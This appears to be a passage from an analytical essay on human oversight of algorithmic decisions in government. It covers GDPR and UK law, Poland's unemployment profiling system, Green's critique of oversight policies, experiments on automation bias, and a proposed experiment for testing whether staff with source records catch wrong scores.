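Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority obtain all the personal data and other information it needs for its work, so it could compare a sample of scores with people's files if the agency had stored the inputs. The GDPR does not give the official who uses the score a similar right.

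### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

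The act also relaxed the old prohibition. An organization can now make most significant decisions automatically if it informs the person and lets her comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The test makes it harder for an organization to avoid the safeguards by having an employee click "approve." A log like Michigan's, with decisive steps only seconds apart, would be strong evidence that nobody was meaningfully involved. But the act does not require the employee to have access to the source records, and it leaves open whether someone who sees only a score can be meaningfully involved. A regulator could reasonably conclude that such a person has too little information.

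| Law | Worker's access to source records | Auditor's or regulator's access | Scored person's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No right | Logs, which may not include the inputs | No right, but deployers must tell her about the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No right | No right | Explanation only |
| GDPR | No right | Regulators can obtain all the data they need | Copy of her own data, with exceptions |
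| UK act of 2025 | No right | Regulator keeps its existing powers | Keeps her existing right to her own data |

### Poland: clerks who rarely changed the result

A Polish system shows that the power to override an algorithm's result may mean little in practice. From 2014, job centers sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer, which combined them with facts such as age, sex and disability to calculate a profile. People in the third profile, whom the system rated as furthest from finding work, could receive very little of this help.

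Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to official figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The foundation's researchers attributed this partly to lack of time, fear of criticism from managers and a belief that the computer was objective.

These clerks could check the inputs more easily than many officials can, because the person who had supplied the answers was sitting in front of them. Access alone evidently did not lead them to challenge the results. But the figure does not measure how many profiles were wrong, and it may understate the clerks' influence, because a clerk could also change a profile by recording an ambiguous answer differently, which would not count as an override.

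Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, instead of a statute, set out which data the system used. The government abolished the profiling the following year. Under the test in the SCHUFA case, the override rate would have been strong evidence that the profile was itself the decision.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that such policies can do more harm than good. Of the 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other policy documents he reviewed from around the world, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasized human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement.

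His first objection is that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. A ban on solely automated decisions has no effect on most child welfare and criminal justice tools, because an official already makes the final decision. It may also encourage agencies to add a person who merely approves the output. Under a right to human review afterward, the harmed person must request the review, and many people lack the knowledge or means to do so.

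Discretion does not solve the problem if officials use it badly. Green cites a study in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges err in the other direction by often overriding recommendations to release defendants, and in several places they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

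The policies that call for meaningful involvement do not define it precisely, but Green finds three common elements. Officials must be able to disagree with the tool, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information. The last element comes closest to requiring access to source records. Green doubts that these elements would improve decisions or that agencies could easily achieve them.

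His second objection is that a promise of oversight makes a faulty tool seem acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing partly because the judges kept their discretion. In 2019, the year it repaired the fault in its scores, Allegheny County similarly defended its tool by pointing to workers' willingness to use their own judgment. An agency or vendor can then blame workers for errors they failed to catch.

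Green would still allow government agencies to use algorithms with human oversight, but they would have to justify each tool first. Under his proposal, an agency would explain in writing why the tool is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the tool improves officials' decisions. The public would then be able to review the explanation, and the agency could not use the tool until its use was democratically approved. If the evidence was insufficient, the agency should not use the tool for those decisions.

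### A reply to Green

Much of the evidence against human oversight comes from studies of people who had little more than the algorithm's output and a short description of the case. In experiments by Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen, online participants read brief profiles of criminal defendants and predicted what the defendants would do. The participants could not open a court file or phone anyone. Child welfare staff have more information, and Green acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners overrode many of the tool's errors. His evidence therefore does not establish that oversight fails when trained officials have the records and the time to read them.

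His proposal also requires a new tool to meet a standard that existing decisions do not have to meet. Supporters of Amsterdam's model made the same complaint when the city went back to relying on its caseworkers. If a tool would help, as Larimer County's seems to have done, people go without that help while it is delayed.

A strict version of the proposal would prevent an agency from gathering the evidence it needs, because a field trial uses the tool on real cases. The agency could instead seek approval for a limited trial with a fixed end date and a plan for judging the results. Amsterdam's three-month pilot worked much like this, and its results are a reason to keep measuring after approval.

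These objections weaken Green's broad claim that people cannot oversee algorithms more than they weaken his demand for evidence. An agency that relies on its staff to catch errors should be able to show how often they catch them.

### Experiments with officials and other decision-makers

The largest experiments on public officials suggest that automation bias is less serious than Green argues. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 members of the public and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on the prediction.

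None of the experiments found that people followed an algorithm's advice more than an expert's. This is good evidence that people don't defer to computers in particular, at least in these experiments. It is weaker evidence that people catch errors, because they could have relied too heavily on both the algorithm and the expert.

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently dominated the Dutch news, had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the result might not last. Participants were given the contradictory information and had no files to search, so the experiments tested only whether they would use a warning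 sign they had already been shown.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers in *"Just Like I Thought"*. The officers tended to trust and follow recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment. Similarly, nobody in the Douglas County meetings questioned a score that supported the team's decision. Explanations of the recommendations did not increase the officers' trust, which suggests that the interpretation tools mentioned in Article 14 may do little by themselves to change how officials respond to a score.

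The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight of a biased system more directly. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI system designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated by gender.

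Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but participants' own prejudices still affected them. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

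The participants judged the candidates from profiles supplied in the experiment. More records about each candidate might not have helped them much, because this kind of bias is a systematic error. Finding it requires comparing many decisions, as the journalists in Rotterdam did.

People can follow biased advice even when they have the underlying documents. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates from resumes using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the system favored one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90 percent of the time.

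Participants could read the source records, which here were the resumes. But the researchers had matched the candidates' qualifications, so closer reading would not have shown one to be clearly better, and the recommendation acted as a tiebreaker. A wrong score may have a similar effect in a child welfare case when the file gives reasons both to investigate and to close the report. However, the participants were not officials and were not responsible for a real applicant.

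Field trials come closer to ordinary working conditions. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received the usual case information in every case and a risk assessment in only some. The assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the assessment would have made them worse. Like the two Colorado trials, this one did not test whether anyone could recognize a miscalculated score.

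### How an agency could test its own staff

None of these experiments compared officials who could open the source records with officials who saw the same wrong scores but had no access to the records. An agency could use old or invented cases to make that comparison without endangering anyone.

The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to test compliance with the AI Act's oversight rules, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a worker has had training and has an override button, but not whether she would notice that a score was calculated without four earlier reports.

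In an experiment, the agency would give staff a set of cases in which most scores were correct and some were wrong. Half the staff, chosen at random, could open the files, while the others would see only the allegation and the score. Everyone would have as much time as on a normal working day. Some of the wrong scores should be too high and others too low, since Allegheny's staff seemed to handle the two differently.

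Suppose staff without the files reject half of the wrong scores, and staff with the files reject 70 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the agency would need roughly 90 decisions about wrong scores in each group. It would need more if each worker judged several cases, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. It would also need to count how often staff rejected correct scores, since a worker who rejected every score would catch every error.

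The agency could add a group that saw the score's inputs but not the files. This would help show whether seeing the inputs makes staff more or less likely to find a mistake. Staff who know they are being tested will probably look harder than they would on a busy day, so even a good result may overstate how many errors they would catch in real cases.
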